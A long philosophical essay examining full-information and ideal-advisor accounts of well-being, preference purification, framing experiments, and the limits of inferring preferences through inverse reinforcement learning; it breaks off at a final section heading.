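In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course of action open to him. His foresight has to cover every course, since he may want something only because he hasn't thought of anything better. John Rawls (1971) similarly defined a person's good as the plan she would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts and on what carrying out the plan would be like.

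In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned the definition into a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the times when it matters. No therapist praises, scolds or rewards her. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, or if the treatment would produce it. For example, a man may dread dogs because one bit him as a child. His dread is irrational if it would fade once he had pictured in this way how harmless most dogs are. If it would never fade, it counts as rational, however odd it looks.

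Brandt required only available information rather than omniscience, meaning roughly the science of the person's own day and whatever else public evidence supported. Loeb objects that this kind of limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. Smoking could then be good for a smoker in 1900 but bad for one today with the same lungs and tastes, merely because scientists in 1900 had not yet linked it to cancer.

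Removing the limit leaves another problem. In a second example from crazy88, someone wants to see a film, and it would be good for her to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self would not want to look it up, because she would already know. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, a name Robert Shope gave it in the 1970s. The definition explains what is good for a person by what she would want if she were ideal, but becoming ideal would change what she needs, and therefore what is good for her.

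Other improvements can have this effect. Without akrasia, the smoker would have no use for a friend who hides her lighter, but the actual smoker may need one badly. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds a case about skill, in which a labourer with little education gets nothing from a difficult theorem, even if his fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to prove more.

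In two papers of 1986, Peter Railton avoided the fallacy by making the ideal self an adviser. Her advice depends on what she would want her actual self to want, which may be quite different from what she wants for herself. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The informed version of him, "Lonnie-Plus", would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, the informed film-goer would want the uninformed one to check the times. Fumagalli notes that even leading critics of these theories regard the change as an improvement. One of them, Rosati (1995), calls the whole family "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

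Railton also gave a reason to think that this standard grows out of people's own doubts rather than being imposed by philosophers. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005), he considers someone who desires a thing but wonders whether it is really part of her good. She typically wonders because she feels she knows too little about the thing, herself or the world, or hasn't thought carefully enough about what she does know. If so, asking for the adviser's opinion extends something she already does. The argument is weaker for someone who has never had such doubts.

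It is unclear what the adviser should base her advice on. Shemmer points out that she and the actual person have different goals, so her wishes for him may be evidence only about her. If she wants leisure for herself and hard labour for him, we would naturally conclude that she perversely wants him to suffer, not that labour is good for him. Requiring her to be benevolent would fix this but make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer suggests requiring instead that her advice be reasonable, and that someone the actual person has reason to trust could in principle see its justification. He finds only one reading of Railton that is coherent and gives determinate answers, and its results don't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

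The proposal about utility fares better here. Under it, the ideal smoker ranks world-states in which the ordinary smoker lives, and she can do this without any concept of well-being. She also has no new goals to set aside, provided that becoming consistent and strong-willed has not changed her old ones. An adviser who knew everything about every possible life would be much less likely to have kept her original goals.

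David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value if we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. On this account, the smoker would imagine the breathless years as fully as she can and then ask herself what she wants to want. Lewis was defining value in general, so his account is closer to a ranking of whole world-states than Railton's account of one person's good is. His condition is fairly modest, since it requires only as much acquaintance as is possible, but how much is possible is the main difficulty for all these theories.

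### Living every life

If the full-information account worked, it would give people a standard for comparing careers, faiths or families that seem to have no common measure. Rosati notes that this would be true even if nobody could use the standard to choose. But there must be something a fully informed person would prefer, and Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable.

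His argument rests on two claims. The first is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who knows what it is like to live them. The second is that living one of these lives can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Given the first claim, an ideal agent can't merely read very good reports of the lives. She has to live them, and there seem to be two ways she could do that.

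In the serial version, the ideal agent lives the possible lives one after another and remembers each. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has no idea what the rest of society might offer. Not knowing the alternatives is part of what this life is like. An ideal agent who comes to the farm after careers in the theatre and at sea can milk the same cows, but she can't experience what it is like not to know the alternatives. If she lived the Amish life first, some other sheltered life would come second, and the same problem would arise.

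The amnesia version avoids this by wiping her memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. She then experiences each life accurately, but she has to judge them all from her final standpoint, which may be so unlike the one she had on the farm that her memories of it mislead her. What felt like peace at the time may seem like confinement in retrospect. Sobel also suspects that suddenly regaining the memories of so many lives might drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane would help only if some sane version of her remained similar enough to the actual person to speak for her.

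Even if the ideal agent stayed sane, she might judge her ordinary life too harshly. Having known something close to perfection, she could see that life roughly as a person might see the prospect of living with a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. She might think this only because of the contrast, when the ordinary life is perfectly good. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as obvious anthropomorphism. That seems too quick. The post is about ideal systems in general, but Sobel's ideal agent is meant to be a version of a particular human being, so we should expect her to react as humans do.

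Some philosophers deny that she has to live the lives. According to the same post, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that a judge could assess a life well from facts about it, because knowing what something is like is not the same as evaluating it. This is true of many comparisons. In an example from the comments, nobody needs to spend a day being beaten by baboons to know that a day with a good book is better. The argument is less convincing for the smoker, who knew the facts about emphysema and still misjudged it.

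*Against utilitarianism* replies more generally that Sobel's argument requires the ideal judge never to err, which is more than any moral theory can promise. It argues that if she may err a little, imperfect memories and incomplete information matter less. This would be a good answer if her job were to detect an independent fact, such as which life contained the most pleasure, because a judge with a slightly faulty memory could still get close. On the full-information view, however, her preference is what makes one life better than the other, so there is no independent fact for her to approximate. If two equally well-qualified versions of her disagree, we can't say that one of them is mistaken.

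### A change of judge

Rosati objects that acquiring full knowledge would change the person who acquires it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains the objection by contrasting two choices. Someone who picks licorice ice cream over peach keeps the tastes she had. Someone who chooses between living in close sympathy with other people and living in stubborn insensitivity to them is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to let die. Fully appreciating each life takes a different kind of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled character, and so no basis for preferring either.

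It is also unclear whether the fully informed adviser would still speak for the original person. If a person's blunt remarks hurt her friends, her adviser needs empathy to understand how, but a person who has no empathy herself may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would order black bottom pie. The complaint has force because it draws on the intuition that first attracted people to desire-based theories. As *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it, the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

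Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information against a related argument of Rosati's. Rosati holds that the full-information view can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser is not a stranger to her. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection in the case of a blunt woman who is content to be blunt.

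Norlin thinks Rosati shows that attempts to imagine the adviser face problems, but not that the adviser is impossible. He notes that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person can know, she might accept the resulting theory. Fumagalli similarly defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He abandons the version that requires complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, which he calls extreme and untenable. How much information people need can vary with the person and the choice. Murphy (1999) goes further, defending a desire theory with no hypothetical conditions. He quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

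A limited standard is sensible for choosing a health plan but harder to apply to complete histories. Nearly any fact might be relevant to some comparison of whole world-states, and an agent who knows only what she is capable of knowing will misunderstand most of what she ranks. The theorist also has to decide where to set the limit. If one more year of study would reverse the agent's ranking of Q and S, then whether quitting has more utility for her depends on that decision.

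### Pictures, statistics and the order of learning

The same facts can produce different desires depending on how they are presented. Velleman (1988), in a critique of Brandt's definition, argues that facts can be represented in many ways and that no one of these is the vivid one. The smoker can learn about lung cancer from a mortality table, a photograph of a tumour or an hour with a dying patient. Each might convey the same risk accurately but leave her more or less averse to smoking. Choosing the most moving presentation doesn't solve the problem, because someone could present the pleasures of smoking just as movingly.

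Loeb adds that the order in which someone learns facts can change how she responds to them, even if she ends up knowing the same things. Suppose the smoker visits the cancer ward first and is so horrified that she can hardly attend to anything said in favour of cigarettes. Had she first spent an evening recalling the best cigarettes of her life, she might have gone to the ward with her mind made up and seen the patients' illness as mainly bad luck. Loeb also notes that repetition can leave people bored, bitter or indifferent, which is a difficulty for a procedure like Brandt's that relies on it.

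A cleverer mind might not be so easily swayed, but giving the smoker one means altering her, and Velleman argues that the earlier problem then returns. No actual person could know everything, so anyone who did would need a significantly different psychology. Many different alterations could make this possible, and they may lead to different desires. There may then be no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything, for the same reason that there may be no answer to how someone would vote if he were twice as intelligent.

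A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests accepting this. A good account of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two nearly identical heads. If some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, perhaps the two can't be compared. Suppose one version ranks A above B above C, and another ranks B above A above C. They agree that A and B are both better than C, but there is no verdict between A and B. This is a reasonable view of well-being, but it does not produce a utility function, which would have to assign numbers to both A and B. Unequal numbers would contradict one version's ranking, and equal numbers would mean indifference, which neither version feels.

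A person's informed selves may also disagree because they come from different times in her life. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. The smoker at twenty and the smoker at sixty would respond differently to the same facts, and it seems arbitrary to let either decide. Averaging their answers requires a way to compare the strength of their preferences, which is the same problem as comparing two people's utilities.

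Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) applies the same idea to artificial intelligence. It proposes that the first superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want under improved conditions, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and act on it where people's extrapolated wishes converge. A comment under the post by crazy88 and a co-author explains how this would handle the bleach example. The AI builds a model of how the thirsty man makes decisions, replaces his false belief about the glass with its own true one, and runs the model again, which then chooses water. To answer Sobel's objections, crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, from different ages and along different paths of development, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. The discordant voices could then reach a decision, and no amnesia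 would be needed because no single version has to live every life. The parliament might still decide that the ordinary person was better off dead, and if most of the paths led to madness, most of its members would be mad. But a procedure for discovering what people value can be useful even if it sometimes fails, whereas a definition of value has to give the right answer every time.

### Preferences that change with the life

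The problem of too many voices also arises between possible lives. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who must choose between a teaching job in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life he chooses, he will come to prefer it. Someone considering marriage, by contrast, will come to prefer whichever life she did not choose, because she will adopt exacting ideals that her own marriage fails to meet if she marries, but will have lower standards for marriage if she stays single.

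Bykvist shows that two natural principles contradict each other in such cases. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her. Let positive numbers stand for favouring a life, negative numbers for disfavouring it and zero for a neutral attitude:

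| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She is neutral about life 1 when she leads it, so by the first principle it isn't good for her. She favours life 2 when she leads it, so it is good for her. Life 1 therefore can't be better than life 2. But she prefers life 1 in both rows (0 to −2, and 8 to 6), so by the second principle life 1 is better. The argument depends only on the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, not on how strongly she feels in one life compared with the other.

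With three lives, the second principle alone leads to a cycle. Suppose her rankings, from best to worst, are 3, 1, 2 if she leads life 1; 1, 2, 3 if she leads life 2; and 2, 3, 1 if she leads life 3. She prefers life 1 to life 2 whether she leads life 1 or life 2, so life 1 is better than life 2. By the same reasoning, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1. Each of her three possible selves could pass any test of consistency, and the cycle appears only when we combine their rankings.

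Full information would help if people's preferences changed only because they learned things. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* (2023) that some changes are more basic than that. A child who wanted to be a firefighter may become an adult who wants to be a tax accountant without having learned anything new about fires. Bykvist considers whether a person's possible selves might agree if each knew how her attitudes would change. A single woman who knew that she wouldn't favour marriage once she was married might stop wanting it. This works for people who want to be married only if they would still like it then, but it fails for people with ideals. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years wants this even for a future in which she has become dishonest and no longer cares.

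Theorists could force agreement by defining the ideal self as one who knows what is objectively desirable and wants only that. Bykvist replies that her desires would then add nothing to the theory, which would amount to the claim that a person's good is whatever is objectively desirable in her life. He concludes that what counts is how a person feels about a life while she leads it, and that we should give up the idea that her preference between two lives determines which is better for her. On this view, life 2 in the table is the better one. Accepting this would be a major concession for anyone who identifies utility with a ranking, because the ranking would no longer determine which life is better.

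### Ranking without experience

The proposal with only two conditions avoids the objections that depend on an impossible mind. The smoker doesn't have to live every life, or be sympathetic and obtuse at once, and her ranking counts even if she understands the lives poorly. Rosati's worry about a change of judge is also much weaker, because a smoker with a stronger will and no circular preferences is recognisably the same woman. But the proposal avoids these objections only by leaving her with the faulty picture of emphysema she started with.

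If she must at least hear what each world-state contains, as the case of the tumour suggested, some of the difficulties return. No human being could keep even one complete history in mind, but she may only need to hear how Q and S differ, since they share a past. Even then, someone has to decide whether to mention the withdrawal or the emphysema first, and whether to describe them in figures or in pictures. If those choices would change her answer, Velleman's and Loeb's objections apply to her as much as to Railton's adviser. She could be perfectly consistent and still rank Q and S differently depending on which presentation she heard.

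The objections about time and changing preferences apply in full. Most of the worlds the smoker ranks contain versions of her who would rank them differently and who may be as consistent and resolute as she is. The simplest solution is to use the ranking of the actual smoker, as she is when she gives it. Bykvist discusses a similar solution for well-being and finds it too insensitive, because it judges a life by the standards of someone who isn't living it. Suppose the smoker gives a very low rank to a world in which she becomes a recluse, although as a recluse she would love her life. The low rank looks wrong as a measure of how well the recluse's life goes, but it is correct as a record of how the smoker ranks that world. Utility in this sense depends on when she gives the ranking, since she can rank the same two histories one way at twenty and the opposite way at sixty.

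Even on a fixed date, a person may have no ranking. The philosopher with offers from Oxford and Sweden may have no preference between them before he chooses, and may form one only by going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a gap in his preferences that he could fill either way "multiply resolvable". A stronger will wouldn't fill it, because he has made no judgement to act on. More information might not fill it either, since he may already know that he would be happy in either place and glad he hadn't chosen the other.

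## The case that there is no such ranking to find

The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden may have no preference until he goes. Some economists think people are often in his position, even when choosing lunch. If so, removing someone's inconsistencies and weakness of will may not reveal any ranking.

These sceptics are attacking a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls "preference purification". An economist who uses it treats some of a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and takes her to prefer what she would have chosen without them. Thaler and Sunstein reason this way when they recommend nudges. The proposal is also a kind of purification, but it corrects only for inconsistency and weakness of will.

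### The agent in the shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method treats a human being as a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a shell of ordinary psychology. The shell gives the agent bad information, calculates badly for it and fails to carry out its decisions. The economist tries to see through the shell to the agent's preferences. But nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its preferences would be coherent.

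Coherent preferences would be easy to explain if they tracked something outside the person. Energy companies sell the same product on different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks, but there is no such ranking of an apple and a Mars bar. Thaler and Sunstein also want people to be better off by their own judgement, so any coherence has to come from the person's own reasoning.

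Psychologists often distinguish a fast, automatic "System 1" from a slow, reflective "System 2". Sceptics doubt that System 2 is the inner agent. They argue that System 1 evolved first and must once have worked without System 2, which may be a later addition that helps with difficult problems. If so, there is little reason to expect System 2 to have a full set of preferences of its own. This is speculative, but the sceptics seem right that those who believe in the inner agent have to show that it exists. As Daniel Kahneman pointed out, consistent choice needs a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent choice does.

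A defender of the proposal can reply that it doesn't require an ideal agent inside the actual one. It describes the ranking a smoker would give if she were ideally consistent and strong-willed, just as calling a glass fragile describes what would happen if someone dropped it. This answers the objection about an inner agent. But something about the actual glass makes it fragile, and something about the actual smoker must likewise make it true that she would give one ranking rather than another.

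### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because that depends on how she arranges the counter. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it to make her customers better off. But she can do this by the customers' own standards only if their underlying preferences don't also depend on the arrangement.

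Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is at the front and would pay slightly extra for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every fact ever published. They ask whether the position of the cake would affect SuperReasoner's choice.

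SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no formula for trading one against the other. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If his reasons leave the choice open, following that feeling breaks no rule of reasoning, and he has made no contrary judgement that he would need self-control to follow. He may therefore take cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday without being irrational.

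The proposal can't avoid this problem by requiring the agent to meet fewer conditions than SuperReasoner does, because such an agent would have more left undecided. The argument does assume that Joe's reasons don't settle the choice between cake and fruit. A customer who cared a great deal about his arteries might have reasons that did. So the example shows that perfect rationality doesn't guarantee a ranking, but it doesn't show that people never have one.

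If a truly rational agent must have a preference between every two options, SuperReasoner would have to make one up where he had none, and he could make it up either way. Infante and colleagues say that such a preference is latent in Joe only "in the most tenuous sense".

The defender can also reply that Joe is ranking world-states, which include where the food is. The game theorist Michael Bacharach held that decision theory doesn't supply facts about which options are the same. So Joe, like Emily with her two mugs, can avoid contradicting himself by ranking cake from the front of the counter above fruit from the back, and fruit from the front above cake from the back. His utility function then depends on where the food is on the counter. But Joe would probably say that he doesn't care about that. The defender has to either credit him with a preference he would disown or accept that he has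 no preference between cake and fruit.

Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for expected utility in 1954, had a similar problem with his own preferences. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of $2,500,000 is 1 and the utility of $500,000 is x, the first preference requires x > 0.1 + 0.89x, or 0.11x > 0.1. The second requires 0.11x < 0.1, so no value of x satisfies both.

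Savage resolved the conflict by asking himself whether he would swap a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Savage trusted his feeling about the new question more than his feelings about the old ones, and someone who trusted a different feeling could have reached different but equally consistent preferences.

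### Preferences made by the question

If people had settled rankings, the way they were asked about them shouldn't matter much. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested this in 1990 with coffee mugs. They asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. As Infante and colleagues observe, being told that the mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

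The best-known experiment of this kind is about a disease that will kill 600 people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. When a separate group was given the same programmes described by the number of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain one, only about a fifth chose it. If the groups were otherwise alike, this difference of around 50 percentage points means that the wording decided the answer for at least half of the students.

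Later studies mostly confirm the effect but find it smaller. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) combined results from 36 research teams and estimated the effect at between 53% and 67% of its original size. David Mandel suspected that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". When he added the word "exactly", the difference fell to 16 percentage points (59% against 43%), with about 38 people in each group. Two researchers on the blog Data Colada repeated his test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong effect even with "exactly".

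One replication failed. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, put a version about COVID to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a difference of only about five points, which could easily be chance. But most of the 11 other estimates from the pandemic that Gaines collected were at least as large as the 36-team one, which counts against the idea that people answer more consistently when the question is real to them. In his own survey, the 134 people who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a bigger difference, of about 20 points, though that group was too small to be conclusive.

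The disease problem threatens only part of a ranking. Nobody's answers suggest doubt that saving 600 people is better than saving 200. But the wording changes people's attitudes to a gamble, and the usual method of finding cardinal utilities relies on such attitudes.

Preference reversals affect the order itself. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. If the prices are right, she is indifferent between the long shot and $6, prefers $6 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the safer bet. She should therefore prefer the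 long shot, but she chose the safer bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the result away in experiments with real money, but they found the same pattern.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further in 2003 and tested an obviously irrelevant influence. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, to say whether they would pay it for each of several products, and then to state the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students with digits in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Some later experimenters have found much weaker anchoring. The original study also gives some support to defenders of the ranking, because nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They agreed on the order of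 two similar things while having little idea what either was worth in money. A ranking of world-states, however, also has to compare very unlike things, such as a year of smoking and a year of somebody's company.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Even if a person has a settled ranking, it might be impossible to infer from her behaviour. Artificial intelligence researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using two unknowns. The reward function R records how good each action in each situation is by her standards. The "planner" p covers everything that turns R into behaviour, including her biases. Her policy π lists what she would do in every possible situation, and a pair of p and R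 explains that policy if p(R) = π.

Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. An observer who knew everything the smoker would ever do could still rule out no account of what she wants. All of these explanations fit her perfectly:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
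|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly rationally |
| To do the opposite | She always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |
| To quit | Rationally, except when a cigarette is within reach |

Her statement that she wants to quit doesn't help, because speech is behaviour too. Under the first explanation, she simply likes saying it.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. The first three explanations in the table are about as short as any can be, since each adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. Reversing both her wants and her planner also turns any explanation into another that is nearly as short, so preferring the simplest can't even show whether she loves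 or hates something. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to contain details of her biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects her more when she is buying chocolate than when she is buying wine. The proof assumes that nobody has rigged the programming language to favour a particular explanation, and the claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, though a believable one.

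This is a serious problem for the view that preferences are only patterns in behaviour, but less of one for the proposal, which bases utility on judgement. The smoker may have a definite opinion about quitting even if her behaviour can't prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where looking inside the person would help. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Someone who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what the processes in her head represented.

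People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, that they did not get from observation alone. Economists make such assumptions openly. One is "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the real probabilities. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this greatly reduces the number of unknowns but still leaves a family of reward functions that fit the same choices. For example, an observer can add a bonus for entering any situation and subtract it when the person leaves, and the person's choices stay the same. Some predictions about new policies are the same for every function in the family, so the remaining uncertainty does not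 affect them.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people who discount the future in ways that can make them change their minds as time passes. Even an observer who has unlimited data on such a person and knows the form of her discounting can't in general work out what she should do if she discounted differently. This matters for the proposal if removing weakness of will means changing how she weighs the present against the future.

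Joe's choices at lunch can show which food is better for him only if we already assume something about how the display affects him. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a model in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in value, multiplied by the attention the person gives to that difference, plus a default pull. Suppose that Joe gives it full attention (a multiplier of 1) and takes the cake 73% of the time when it is at the front, which is a log-odds of about 1. The cake could be better for him by 1 with no pull, or worse by 1 with a pull of 2, and watching him for longer won't tell us which. Suppose he then takes the cake 27% of the time when it is at the back, a log-odds of about −1. If being at the front helps cake and fruit equally, the two have the same value for him. If it helps only the cake, the fruit is better by 1.

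### Keeping the choices that agree

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that doesn't look for a hidden ranking. They describe each choice by the objects on offer and by "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may affect behaviour but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. In the cafeteria, the foods are the objects and the display is an ancillary condition. As Fumagalli reports, one object is unambiguously better than another if the person choosing never chooses the second when the first is available.

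Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale roll that Joe never takes when there is cake or fruit. Cake and fruit are then both unambiguously better than the roll, but neither is unambiguously better than the other. This differs from indifference, because if Joe were indifferent between them, adding five pence to the cake should make him take it every time, but he may still take the fruit when it is at the front. The ranking is therefore only partial, so it gives Joe no utility function.

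Bernheim and Rangel can fill some of the gaps by excluding suspect choices, such as those a person made when she couldn't process information or carry out her plans. If the smoker refuses cigarettes when she is calm and accepts them only when overwhelmed by craving, excluding the choices she made while overwhelmed leaves a clear answer. In later work, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options despite having the information to understand them, and would have chosen differently had she understood. Somebody still has to decide which conditions are irrelevant and which choices are suspect. Like revealed preference, the method can't rank most pairs of world-states.

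Infante and colleagues would accept a different compromise, which they call regularisation. An economist studying where unemployed people live may have to give one address to somebody with two homes. She does this to make her model work, without believing she has found his true home. A doctor choosing for an unconscious patient could tidy up the patient's inconsistent survey answers in the same way. Utility would then still be a useful number, but it would come partly from whoever did the tidying, whereas under the proposal it comes from the agent.

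### Fumagalli's replies

The most thorough recent answer to the sceptics is Fumagalli's defence of reasonably informed and consistent preferences, in which he takes on five objections.

Fumagalli replies to the charge of assuming an inner agent by saying that his conditions concern what a person's preferences are like, not the mental process that produced them. An economist can check whether preferences are transitive and well informed without any theory of who is doing the reasoning. He offers Bernheim and Rangel's method as proof that this is possible, and mentions Bernheim's view that people often combine the many aspects of their experience "only when called to" choose. This is a good defence of a theory that allows gaps in the ranking, but anyone who needs a complete ranking would concede most of the sceptics' case by accepting it.

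Fumagalli also argues that economists can reconstruct informed preferences, because inconsistencies are rarely widespread enough to prevent it and many people will correct an intransitive choice once they notice it. Economists can also use evidence other than choices. Eye-tracking can show whether a shopper noticed an option, and factual questions can show whether she understood it. If her valuations still vary, economists can use them to set upper and lower limits on what the option is worth to her. If a student's price for a mug runs from $3 to $7 depending on the question, she should buy it at $2 and refuse it at $10. These limits are often all that a policymaker needs, but they leave the mug and $5 unranked.

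Another objection, from Hausman, is that preferring something never makes it good for a person, however well informed she is. Fumagalli replies that most cases are uncontroversial and that the hard ones are hard for every theory of welfare. Hausman would treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, but that evidence is difficult to check without a theory of welfare. The proposal can avoid this dispute as long as it claims to define only utility, not well-being.

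Critics also complain that economists use "preference" for several things, including patterns of choice and mental attitudes. Fumagalli thinks that different meanings may suit different purposes. That is sensible advice for an economist with a particular task, but the proposal needs a single meaning, because the smoker's choices and her judgement rank Q and S differently.

The remaining objection is that preferences result from deliberation, so welfare economists should start from the more basic desires that go into it. Fumagalli would rather refine the idea of preference than replace it, for instance by separating preferences that depend on beliefs about consequences from those that don't. He adds that basic desires can also be vague, and that a desire may come at the start of deliberation and still be open to revision. These points are reasonable, but a defender of the proposal might do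 better to welcome the objection, since desires could be the facts about the smoker that make one ranking hers.

### Attraction, motivation and judgement

Fanciullo develops an account of this kind in *On Sense and Preference*. In an example he takes from Hausman, Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. She prefers wine in one sense, but all things considered she prefers water. Fanciullo explains this by distinguishing two kinds of desire. People have a genuine desire for what attracts them, and a merely behavioural desire for anything they are motivated to do, such as going to the dentist. Jill genuinely prefers wine but behaviourally prefers water.

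Behavioural preferences match a person's choices by definition, but satisfying them may do her no good. Satisfying her genuine preferences, or at least seeming to, plausibly does her some good, but people act against their genuine preferences every day. Fanciullo concludes that economists have been looking for a kind of preference that both explains choice and measures welfare, and that there isn't one. Even a perfectly rational person's preferences wouldn't do both, since she might choose to suffer in somebody else's place.

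The smoker's judgement that quitting is better is neither a behavioural preference nor a genuine one. She smokes, so her behavioural preference is for smoking. She may feel about quitting as most people feel about going to the dentist, in which case her genuine preference is for smoking too. Yet the proposal relies on her judgement that quitting is better. That judgement is closer to Hausman's own definition of a preference, which is how a person ranks two things after thinking about everything she takes to bear on their value. Fanciullo treats preference in Hausman's sense as behavioural preference, which overlooks people who do all that thinking, conclude that quitting is better, and still smoke.

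His account is more helpful about where rankings come from. He argues that desires are more basic than preferences, because a person can want a glass of water and want to catch her flight without preferring either until she learns that she can't have both. He also cites the philosopher John Pollock's calculation that if preferences between pairs were basic, a brain would have to store more of them than there are particles in the universe, whereas about 600 facts about desires could generate them all. This is the best available answer to the worry that nobody has a ranking of world-states she has never considered, since she doesn't need to have stored a ranking if the strengths of her desires already determine it.

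The answer works only if those strengths stay fixed, and Joe's apparently don't. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer model such consumers by assuming that each feature of a product has a true weight, but that consumers weigh a feature differently when it stands out. With enough observations, an economist who accepts the model can recover the true weights and learn whether Joe prefers cake or fruit. But Joe would make the same choices if he had no true weights, only one set of weights when the cake is in front of him and another when it isn't.

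## Does consistency single out one ranking?

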